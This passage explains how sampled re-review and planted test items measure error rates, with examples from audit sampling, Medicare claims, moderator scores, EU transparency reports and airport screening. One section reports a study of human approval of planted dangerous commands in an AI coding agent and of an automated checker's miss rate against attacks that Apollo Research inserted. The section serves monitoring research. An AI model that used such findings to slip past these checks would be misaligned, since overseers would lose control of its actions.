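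A sample spread over the year will usually catch a long lapse. Suppose a company pays invoices at a steady rate and the manager stops signing them for a month. A random sample of 59 would miss the lapse less than 1% of the time. If the lapse lasted only a week, the sample would miss it about a third of the time.

Software can pick the invoices at random, or the auditor can take every 200th one from a random starting point. Regular intervals can produce an unrepresentative sample when the list has a pattern. The AICPA describes a construction payroll arranged in teams of ten, each with one crew leader, where taking every tenth name selects either all the crew leaders or none of them.

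Auditors ordinarily count a sampled item as a deviation if its document is missing and nothing else shows that the control operated. Under that rule, the Canadian radiology programme that left about 535 of its 2,241 sampled reports unchecked would have had a rate of about 24% instead of 0.7%. That figure would greatly overstate radiologists' errors, but the rule removes any advantage in losing records that would show a deviation.

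### Where 59, 45 and 22 come from

The sample size depends on three numbers the auditor chooses in advance. The tolerable deviation rate is the highest rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The expected deviation rate is the auditor's forecast, often based on the previous year's results. The risk of over-reliance is the chance of accepting a control whose true deviation rate is at the tolerable limit. A 5% risk of over-reliance corresponds to 95% confidence.

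*AS 2315*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), is the current US standard for audits of listed companies. It suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has little other evidence that it works. A rate of 10% or more may be reasonable if the auditor plans to rely on the control less, or will also question staff and watch them work.

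Most auditors expect no deviations and accept the control only if they find none. If the true rate is exactly at the tolerable limit T, the chance that n items contain no deviations is (1 − T)ⁿ. That chance must not exceed the accepted risk R, so

n = ln(R) / ln(1 − T), rounded up

For a 5% limit and a 5% risk, this is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. The other common sizes come from the same formula:

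| Tolerable rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

The rule of three can also be used to find the sample size, by dividing 3 by the tolerable deviation rate. For a rate of 5%, this gives 60, the sample size the PCAOB uses in its own example.

A clean sample, one with no deviations, is much less informative about deviation rates below the limit. The next table gives the chance that a control passes, meaning that its sample is clean.

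| True deviation rate | Sample of 22 | Sample of 45 | Sample of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 64% | 55% |
| 2% | 64% | 40% | 30% |
| 5% | 32% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |

A control that fails once in 20 times still passes a 22-item test about a third of the time. A 59-item test will reject a control almost half the time even if it fails only once in 100 times, well within the 5% limit. The PCAOB is less concerned about wrongly rejecting a control than wrongly accepting one, because after a rejection the auditor does extra work and ordinarily reaches the right conclusion.

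### What one deviation does

Suppose the auditor tests 59 invoices and finds one without a signature. The deviation rate in the sample is 1.7%, which is below the 5% limit, but the auditor has to compare that limit with the highest rate that is still plausible. The exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound for one deviation in 59 is 7.8%, so the control fails the test.

In the PCAOB's example with 60 items, an auditor may accept the control after finding no deviations, and may conclude that the risk is too high after finding two or more. The example doesn't cover finding exactly one. One deviation would put the upper limit at 7.7%, which is above the tolerable rate, but the PCAOB leaves such decisions to the auditor's judgement.

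An auditor who expects a deviation or two can plan for them. The AICPA's table for a 5% limit and 95% confidence shows how quickly the sample grows:

| Expected deviation rate | Sample size |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 |
| 1% | 93 |
| 1.5% | 124 |
| 2% | 181 |
| 3% | 361 |

With 93 items, the auditor can accept the control after finding one deviation. A control with a true deviation rate of 1% then passes 76% of the time, up from 55%. When the expected rate is close to the limit, distinguishing the two takes so many items that the AICPA doubts the test is worth its cost. If the auditor expects a rate above the limit, the AICPA suggests skipping the test and checking the transactions directly.

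Auditors also have to ask why a deviation happened. A manager forgetting to sign an invoice while on holiday and a clerk forging a signature each count as one deviation, but the forgery also casts doubt on other parts of the audit.

### What large audit firms do

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of the Big Four accounting firms and two other international firms. Five of the six gave figures for tests of controls. The last column gives the sample sizes those figures imply if the auditor expects no deviations.

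| Firm | Confidence | Expected deviations | Tolerable rate | Implied sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60–90% | 0 | 10% | 9–22 |
| 2 | 90% | 0 | 10% | 22 |
| 3 | 90% | 0 | 6–9.5% | 24–38 |
| 4 | 90–95% | 0 | 5–10% | 22–59 |
| 6 | 90–95% | 0–1 | 6–10% | 22–49 |

Christensen and colleagues give the overall range of sample sizes as 22 to 59 items, leaving out confidence levels below 90%. They suggest that firm 1 may use the lower levels when it audits a company's accounts without also giving an opinion on its controls. At 60% confidence, a control passes if all nine sampled items are clean, and a control that fails 10% of the time would pass 39% of the time.

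Five of the firms let auditors choose items haphazardly, meaning without any conscious pattern but also without random numbers. Only one of the five said it requires a larger sample when they do. The calculations above assume a random draw, and Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that auditors struggle to choose without bias. They also point out that drawing a random sample in Excel is easy, so there is little reason not to use one.

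The firms respond to deviations differently. Two said that an auditor can double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations are found. Doubling once after a single deviation does little harm if the auditor fixed the rule in advance, although it sounds like what Levine warns against, which is adding items because the first result was disappointing. With 59 items and a 5% limit, one doubling raises the risk of accepting a control whose deviation rate is exactly at the limit from 4.8% to 5.6%. Doubling again after each new deviation would raise the risk further.

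Another firm rarely extends the sample, because it expects to find more deviations. Auditors can instead look for a second control that covers the same risk, or stop relying on the control and test more transactions directly.

The survey covers what national experts said about their firms' policies in 2015. Audit teams may have worked differently, and the policies may have changed since.

### Why auditors can accept a 5% or 10% limit

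Auditors accept a 10% failure rate in a control that protects a company's money partly because a missing approval doesn't make a payment wrong. The PCAOB notes that a payment without evidence of approval may still be properly authorised and recorded, so errors in the accounts should normally be rarer than deviations from the control.

The other reason is that auditors don't depend on the control alone. An appendix to *AS 2315* has a simple model of how the different checks combine:

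audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × detail risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises, and control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop it. Analytical risk is the chance that the auditor's broader comparisons, such as this year's costs against last year's, don't reveal it. Detail risk is the chance that direct tests of individual transactions miss it too.

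Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100% (the worst case), expects the controls to stop half of serious errors, and thinks the comparisons would miss 30%. The direct tests can then have up to a 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, risk of missing serious errors. If the control test fails and the auditor stops relying on the controls, this limit drops to about 17%, and the auditor has to test more transactions. A wrong conclusion about the control weakens the audit, but other checks may still catch the error.

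The PCAOB warns auditors that risk levels from other fields may not suit them, because an audit combines many related tests. An organisation with no other checks behind its checkpoint therefore lacks the justification auditors have for a sample as small as 59.

In the running example, a 5% limit would also be useless, because even a reviewer who read nothing would be well within it. The limit has to be below the base rate for the test to reveal anything about the reviewer.

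### A signature shows only that someone signed

The calculations so far work for any definition of a deviation, and auditors can easily choose one that reveals little about whether the manager checked anything. The AICPA describes a test of controls as a way to find out whether people performed the necessary procedures, how they performed them, and who did so. A signature on an invoice is good evidence of who approved it, but weak evidence that the manager compared the invoice with the order and the delivery record. It also doesn't show how carefully the manager made any comparison.

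An auditor can test an approval in three main ways:

| Test | What the auditor does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the signature | Checks that an authorised person signed before payment | The manager may have signed without reading |
| Ask the approver | Asks which documents they compare and what they would query | The manager may describe a procedure they don't follow |
| Reperform the check | Compares the same documents and decides whether to approve | The invoice may have been correct whether or not the manager read it |

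Inspecting signatures takes the least work, and it finds failures such as payments made without approval or before it. But in the running example, all 48,500 approvals have a log entry naming the approver, so a sample of any size would contain no deviations, even if the first reviewer had read none of the requests.

Questions can reveal that a manager doesn't understand what they are supposed to check. An auditor might ask which invoices the manager last sent back and why, since a manager who can't name any may not be checking them. The auditor can also watch the manager work, though the manager may take more care while being watched. Under *AS 2315*, inquiries and observation can add to the assurance from a sample and so justify a higher tolerable rate.

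Reperforming the check is re-review with the auditor as the second reviewer. It is the only one of the three tests that can identify an approved invoice as wrong. It still can't show that the manager checked the invoices, because most invoices are correct. In the running example, a sample of 59 would be clean 61% of the time for the first reviewer and 55% of the time for a reviewer who read nothing. A clean result is therefore better evidence that the invoices are correct than that the manager checked them.

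Under the PCAOB's rules, sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence, or to those that depend mainly on dividing a job between people. Even when a control does leave a record, the record may contain only a name and a date. A company that wants its approvals to be testable could have managers note which documents they compared and any differences they found. An auditor could then reperform the comparison, although managers might fill in the notes without checking carefully.

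An auditor can use one sample, which the PCAOB calls a dual-purpose sample, to test both the control (the manager's signature on each invoice) and the recorded amount. The auditor evaluates the two results separately, and the sample must be large enough for the more demanding test. A signed invoice with a wrong amount is a bad approval and suggests that the manager isn't checking properly, while an unsigned invoice with the right amount suggests careless record-keeping. Counting only missing signatures would therefore miss the bad approvals.

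### Auditors who overlook errors

Reperformance also depends on the auditor noticing errors. *AS 2315* separates sampling risk, which comes from testing only some of the items, from nonsampling risk, which includes an auditor's failure to recognise an error in a document they have examined. The PCAOB says that good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level, and the model in the standard's appendix assumes it is negligible.

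Evidence from cervical screening suggests that assumption is optimistic. Rescreeners recognised only about 30% of missed slides. If auditors recognised the same share of the wrong invoices they looked at, a control with a 5% error rate would pass a 59-item test 41% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Auditors probably do better, because a wrong total is easier to see than a few abnormal cells, but the PCAOB gives no figure for how often they miss errors.

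The paragraph on nonsampling risk is the only part of *AS 2315* about to change. The amendment takes effect on 15 December 2026, as part of a package of rules on quality control in audit firms. The package was originally due to take effect on 15 December 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), but the PCAOB postponed it by a year. The PCAOB kept the new date when it revised the main quality-control standard in September 2026.

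The current paragraph refers auditors to an older quality-control standard, AS 1110. Accounting Today's *PCAOB postpones QC 1000 effective date* lists AS 1110 among the rules the PCAOB will withdraw on the same day, so the amendment probably updates that reference. The paragraphs on tolerable rates and evaluating a sample do not change.

### Medicare's yearly re-review

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, uses re-review to estimate an error rate instead of testing it against a limit. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) reviews a stratified random sample of claims every year, according to its *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. The claims come from traditional Medicare, which pays providers for each service. CMS asks the hospitals, doctors and suppliers for their records and checks whether Medicare paid each claim properly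 under its rules on coverage, coding and payment.

CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) describes a sample of 49,061 claims, of which reviewers completed 37,651. Much of the difference is probably due to a planned cut, since AAPC, an association of medical coders, reports that CMS permanently reduced the yearly sample from 50,000 claims to 37,500, starting in 2025. The cut doesn't bias the estimate if CMS dropped the claims at random.

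The reviewers estimated that 6.55% of the money paid on claims from July 2023 to June 2024 was paid improperly, or $28.8 billion out of $439.9 billion, with a 95% interval from 5.9% to 7.2%. For the following year's claims, Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026) gives a rate of 7.32%, or $33.96 billion. If the newer estimate is about as precise as the older one, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, so the rise of 0.77 points could be due to chance.

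These percentages are shares of money, so a large claim affects them more than a small one. They also include underpayments, which made up about $1 billion of the 2025 total. For both reasons, they aren't quite the same as the share of approvals that were bad.

CMS reviews some kinds of claim much more heavily than others. Medical equipment and supplies accounted for 2% of spending in the 2025 report but 23% of the completed reviews. The estimated rate for equipment and supplies was 24.1%, compared with 3.1% for inpatient hospital stays. Even after 8,650 reviews, the confidence interval for equipment and supplies ran from 16.7% to 31.6%.

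The inspector general ran the measurement from 1996 to 2002 and reviewed about 6,000 claims a year. That was enough to estimate a national rate but, according to CMS, too few to estimate separate rates by type of service or provider.

### How much of the rate is missing paperwork

Most of the improper payments in the 2025 report were ones that reviewers couldn't verify from the records:

| Reason | Share of improper payments | Amount |
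|---|---|---|
| Insufficient documentation | 53.0% | $15.3 billion |
| No documentation | 12.0% | $3.5 billion |
| Treatment not medically necessary | 15.3% | $4.4 billion |
| Incorrect coding | 11.1% | $3.2 billion |
| Other | 8.5% | $2.5 billion |

The two documentation categories make up 65% of the total. They include claims where the provider never replied, the doctor's order was missing, or there was no proof that a supplier delivered the goods. Some of these patients surely needed and received the treatment, and others may not have. If every payment with poor paperwork was correct, the improper rate would be 2.3% instead of 6.55%.

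CMS counts missing records as errors, as auditors do with missing invoices, and for a similar reason: a provider could otherwise escape a finding by not replying. But people who read that Medicare improperly paid $28.8 billion may think all of it was wasted. A team that re-reviews approvals can avoid this confusion by reporting the approvals it judged bad separately from those it couldn't judge.

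The rate also depends on how strictly reviewers apply the documentation rules. It rose from 3.6% in 2008 to 12.4% in 2009, as payments with insufficient documentation increased from 0.6% to 4.3% of spending and those for unnecessary treatment increased from 1.4% to 6.3%. Providers are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year, so stricter reviewing is a more plausible explanation. From 2014 to 2025 the rate fell from 12.7% to 6.55%, and a decline in insufficient documentation accounts for about three-quarters of that. Better record-keeping alone could explain that part of the decline, without any change in which treatments Medicare paid for.

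Complete paperwork doesn't prove that a payment was right either. CMS says the programme isn't designed to measure fraud, and some of the payments it counts as correct may be fraudulent. A supplier who invents a patient visit can also fake the records for it. In the 2025 sample, many of the claims for urological supplies that had no documentation were part of an investigation called Operation Gold Rush. Medicare had already suspended payment on those claims, so they added nothing to the improper payment rate.

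## Accuracy scores for content moderators

Medicare's re-review gives an error rate for a whole payment system, while social media companies have used similar samples to score individual moderators. A moderator decides whether a post breaks the platform's rules, and a bad approval is a post wrongly left up. Each week an auditor re-judges some of the moderator's decisions, and the moderator's accuracy score is the share on which they agree.

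### How the audits work

According to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), the company audited a sample of reviewers' decisions every week and regularly audited the auditors too. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. A moderator there made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random for a Cognizant quality assurance worker to judge again. Facebook's own staff then checked some of the quality assurance worker's decisions.

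The accuracy target was 95%, and moderators who fell below it risked losing their jobs, usually after coaching and a remedial programme. At Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, the target was 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019). Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reports that the site regularly missed it. Facebook aimed for an overall error rate below 1%, but Vice points out that this would still mean many mistakes. With over 10 million posts to review each week, 1% is about 100,000 errors.

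Moderators in Phoenix could dispute an error with the quality assurance worker, which staff called "getting the point back". Cognizant later required moderators to persuade a more experienced colleague first. Some disputes went to Facebook for a final decision, though Newton heard that the answer sometimes came after Cognizant had fired the moderator. One former quality assurance worker said that moderators had threatened him in the car park over his rulings, and that he began bringing a gun to work. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) also found that these disputes took up moderators' time and worsened the atmosphere at work.

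A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that such stories didn't reflect most contractors' daily experience. Companies other than Facebook and Cognizant also score moderation. In *Social Media*, the contractor TaskUs advertises a "moderation quality score" of 93% for one client.

### One score for different mistakes

The Phoenix score counted a wrongly removed post and a wrongly kept one as the same error. It also counted an error when a moderator rightly removed a post but for the wrong reason. The table compares a moderator who removes nothing with one who reads the posts, assuming that 30 of each moderator's 1,500 posts (2%) break the rules. It leaves out removals made for the wrong reason.

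| | Removes nothing | Reads the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 0 of 1,470 | 44 of 1,470 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 10% |

If 2% of posts break the rules, the moderator who removes nothing meets a 98% target on average, but the one who catches nine-tenths of the violations doesn't. If 10% broke the rules, removing nothing would score 90%. Two equally skilled moderators can therefore have different scores because their queues contain different shares of violations. Facebook's moderators reviewed posts that users had reported, so more than 2% of those posts may well have broken the rules, although one employee told Newton that most of what he saw was mild.

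If 2% of posts are violations, a sample of 50 contains one violation on average, and more than a third of samples contain none. We can learn almost nothing from such a sample about whether the moderator recognises violations. Sampling removed and kept posts separately, and reporting an error rate for each, would at least show whether the moderator tends to remove acceptable posts or keep violating ones.

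### Missing the target by chance

A moderator with 50 audited decisions and a 98% target can make one error and pass. Two errors give 96%, which is a fail. If the moderator's true accuracy is 98%, the chance of passing is

0.98⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ = 36.4% + 37.2% = 73.6%

A moderator who is exactly as accurate as the company requires still scores below the target in 26% of weeks, and has only a 29% chance of meeting it four weeks in a row.

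| True accuracy | Chance of missing a 98% target in a given week |
|---|---|
| 99% | 9% |
| 98% | 26% |
| 97% | 44% |
| 95% | 72% |
| 90% | 97% |

Small changes in sample size also affect how often a moderator fails. With 49 audited decisions, a single error lowers the score to 97.96%, which is enough to fail, so a moderator who is right 98% of the time fails in 63% of weeks.

Pooling 13 weeks gives 650 decisions and allows 13 errors. A moderator with a true accuracy of 99% misses the target less than 1% of the time, and one at 95% almost never meets it. One at exactly 98% fails about 43% of the time, which is unavoidable when the target equals the moderator's true accuracy. To avoid punishing people for bad luck, a company could act only when the upper end of the confidence interval is below the target.

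As with radiology departments, the same audits are much better evidence about the whole site than about any one moderator. The Phoenix site had about 1,000 moderators, so 50 audits each per week would total 50,000. Newton puts the site's score at around 92%, and chance would move a figure based on that many decisions by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so by the auditors' standard the site really was below its 95% target.

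### Agreement with the auditor

One moderator told Newton that "accuracy is only judged by agreement". If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct in his score.

Auditors' mistakes can also lower the score. If an auditor is wrong about 2% of posts, even a perfect moderator will average 98% and miss the target one week in four. If the moderator is also wrong about 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the moderator and auditor will agree on about 96% of posts and the moderator will miss the target in nearly 60% of weeks. Disputes correct only some of the auditor's mistakes, because moderators will contest errors they didn't make but have no reason to report ones the auditor overlooked. An auditor who expects a confrontation in the car park may also let doubtful decisions pass, as radiologists do out of kindness to colleagues.

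These problems are worse when the rules are unclear. Facebook acknowledged in *Hard Questions* that judgements can vary if its policies aren't specific enough. In Phoenix, official rule changes usually came every other Wednesday, and managers posted further guidance almost daily. "I hate all men" broke the rules, but in January 2019 Facebook began to allow it from someone who mentioned a recent break-up. After the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video, then a few hours later to leave it up. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because an outdated post appeared at the top of their feed.

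If a moderator followed the first instruction about the video and an auditor followed the second, they would disagree, and the moderator would lose a point. For the score to be fair, the auditor would have to apply the rule that was in force when the moderator made the decision. The auditor would also need a way to record that the rule didn't settle the case, so the company could fix the rule instead of blaming the moderator.

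In the short term, the auditor decides what counts as an error, so moderators who want to keep their jobs do best by predicting the auditor's answer. Usually that means applying the policy, but not always. When Facebook's rules didn't cover erotic asphyxiation, a team leader in Phoenix decided that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. If moderators and auditors both learn a rule like that, they agree more often, whether or not Facebook would have accepted the rule. Only the further check by Facebook's own staff could reveal that Facebook would reject it, and former moderators said that managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook.

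### What the Digital Services Act requires

These audits were internal, but EU law now makes platforms publish some figures on accuracy. The Digital Services Act requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. It doesn't require the same for human moderators, who have a separate section in the template set by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), so platforms can keep scores like those in Phoenix private.

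The law doesn't define accuracy, and Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should read it as precision and recall. They connect each measure to a right the law has to balance. Low precision means a platform removes many legitimate posts, which interferes with freedom of expression. Low recall means it leaves up much of the illegal content, including hate speech, which bears on the right not to suffer discrimination.

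Estimating recall takes a lot of work because it requires a sample of the posts that are still visible. If 1% of visible posts break the rules, estimating that share to within a fifth of its value takes about 9,500 judgements. If 0.1% do, it takes about 96,000. Stratified sampling saved up to half of the work in simulations, and Pinterest makes similar measurements every day, which shows that a large platform can do this routinely.

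Wei and colleagues also tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities. They estimated that moderators had removed 10% of the attacks in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice. Both figures are upper limits, because the calculation counts every removed comment as a personal attack. The published intervals are also too narrow. The r/legaladvice figure is based on about six attacks among 400 labelled comments. A simple exact calculation gives it a range of roughly 70% to 93%, compared with the published 81% to 86%.

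In its early draft of the template, the Commission asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) notes that in the final version the Commission asks for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and for a description of how the platform calculated them. The wording is odd, since recall depends on the violations the system did not remove.

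### The first standardised reports

Very large platforms had to use the template from July 2025, so their first standardised reports cover the second half of that year and were due by the end of February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight of them. If a platform's three figures all describe the same set of posts, they also imply what share of those posts broke the rules:

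violating share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation. YouTube's row leaves out advertisements, which it reported separately.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
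| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |

YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% is not evidence that its software detects violations well, because a system that removed nothing from the same posts would also have scored 98.9%. By YouTube's own figures, the software found about one in every 670 violations.

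Pinterest, X and TikTok seem much better at finding violations, but their figures imply that most of the posts they tested broke the rules, which can't be true of ordinary posts. These platforms may have tested their software on posts that someone had already flagged, in which case violations that nobody noticed wouldn't lower their recall. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one set of posts. They could be averages over countries or come from different samples. Comparing recall between platforms is meaningless until they use the same kind of test set.

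The law also requires platforms to report the figures for each official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country instead, and that Pinterest gave no breakdown. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had criticised many platforms for not explaining how they compiled their earlier statistics.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could satisfy the law by defining accuracy as the share of its decisions not overturned on appeal. The platform could then improve its accuracy by granting fewer appeals. While a moderator in Phoenix could lose their job for missing an accuracy target, a platform can't miss one because the law doesn't require it to set a target in advance.

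### What appeals add

Users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the law's first two years, according to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the 30% isn't an error rate for all decisions. Independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but those cases were an even more selective sample.

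Successful appeals can still show that a platform made at least a certain number of mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that removes a million posts, aims to get no more than 3% wrong, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. The platform has conceded that 4.7% were wrong, so it missed its target even if every uncontested removal was correct. This conclusion holds unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistaken, provided that the appeal reviewer used the same evidence and standard that were used in the first decision. All three researchers work at Meta, which owns Facebook, and the paper is purely theoretical, but the argument is sound and needs no sample.

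A moderator may have few decisions reversed because users don't know they can appeal, don't bother, or lose appeals they should have won, so a low number of reversals is not evidence of accuracy.

Appeals are weakest as evidence about bad approvals because they mostly concern removals. Someone whose post is removed knows about it and has a reason to complain, while the author of a harmful post that stays up has no reason to appeal. Somebody else has to see the post, object to it and report it, and then persist if the moderator leaves it up. This may not happen if a fraudulent advertisement fools everyone who sees it, or if members of a private group welcome a post that breaks the rules.

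The number of posts a platform first left up and then removed after a report gives a minimum for the violations it missed, and so a maximum for its recall. With a million removals and 140,000 such corrections, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 88%, even if every removal was right. Actual recall could be 80% or 20%, depending on how many violations nobody reported. Estimating it requires re-reviewing a random sample of the posts that stayed up.

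## Covert test items and their cost compared with re-review

A random sample of approvals is almost entirely harmless, so a second reviewer may have to read thousands to find a few dozen mistakes. Covert test items avoid this by supplying the mistakes. Someone makes bad actions for the purpose, places them among real requests without telling the first reviewer which ones they are, and counts how many get through:

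miss rate = test items approved ÷ test items shown

If the first reviewer in the running example approves 197 of 246 test items, the miss rate is 80%. Those approvals don't need a second review, because whoever made the items knows they are bad. So the result doesn't depend on a second reviewer's skill, which is the weak point of re-review in radiology and cervical screening.

### What test items can't measure

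The measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of bad action that the team planted. Suppose 300 of the 500 bad actions in the running example are obvious, and the first reviewer misses 70% of them. The other 200 are subtle, and the reviewer misses 95%. The overall miss rate is 80%, but the team would report 70% if it planted only obvious actions and 95% if it planted only subtle ones. The test items also won't include any kind of bad action that nobody on the team thought of.

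Test items also can't show how often real bad actions occur. A first reviewer who misses 80% of bad actions lets through 400 if the agent proposes 500, but only four if it proposes five. The test gives the same result in both cases.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people catch dangerous commands in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

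Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6% (95% interval about 11.6% to 15.8%), so the miss rate was about 86%. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is that people stop reading. Some of the drop could also arise because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Either way, a team that placed all its test items at the start of a shift would probably underestimate its miss rate.

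Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its software that checks an agent's actions instead of asking the user. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the ones it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed were harder for people to catch too. Having these testers check everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

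The study has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad approval and may have been less careful than real users. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and people might miss subtle ones more often. Since each tester saw only one test item, the study measures how testers did on average and can't separate careful people from careless ones.

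Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the result to support making auto mode the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, and the finding that people miss most of the dangerous commands doesn't depend on how good auto mode is.

In another test with planted items, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. After Anthropic improved auto mode, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic is more cautious about this result and warns readers not to treat 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses. The same caution applies to the 13.6%.

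### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used covert test items for decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fake. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the fake threats, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

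In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at one European airport took over four years, to find how many tests it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them.

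A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues cite advice to aim for at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. The formula they use to predict reliability is

new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390. Facebook's contractor scored moderators on 50 or 60 decisions a week, most of which probably involved no violation.

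Scores on fake weapons are useful only if they predict how well screeners find real ones. The airport also ran smuggling tests, in which people went through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and Buser and colleagues had nearly 1,200 results from them. Screeners who found more of the projected images were also more likely to find the real items. An earlier study they cite found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another, so the link may be weak at some airports. Smuggling tests are more realistic than projected images, but the airport ran only about one for every thousand images.

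### When staff recognise a test

A test item that looks fake can make a reviewer seem better than they are. A US Federal Aviation Administration plan from 2000, Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, proposed checking for this problem by comparing projected images with real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

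The problem mostly affected images of loose items in trays. After the machine added a weapon, 65% of these images looked wrong in some way, compared with 8% of the images of bags. An airport could fix much of this by projecting weapons only into bags, but the tests would no longer measure how well screeners check trays.

Screeners at that airport found 88% of the projected images, but some of those may have been easy to recognise as fake. A test of agent approvals would have a similar flaw if it used a command that deletes a folder the project doesn't have, or one unrelated to the user's request. Someone familiar with the project should look at each test item in context before it is used.

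Staff can also learn to recognise even realistic tests. According to *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration, its testers design harder tests once officers begin to detect the existing ones consistently. That keeps the tests useful for training but makes scores from different years hard to compare. Scores may rise only because staff have learned the tests, or fall only because the tests became harder. Keeping a few items unchanged and using them rarely would help to separate these explanations.

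### Frequent tests change what they measure

Smear rescreeners may miss errors partly because abnormal slides are so rare, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) warned in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that this is dangerous in searches for tumours or for knives in luggage. The effect also occurs when people compare things closely. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, forensic trainees and novices missed 29% of matches when half the pairs matched, but 13% when matches were more common.

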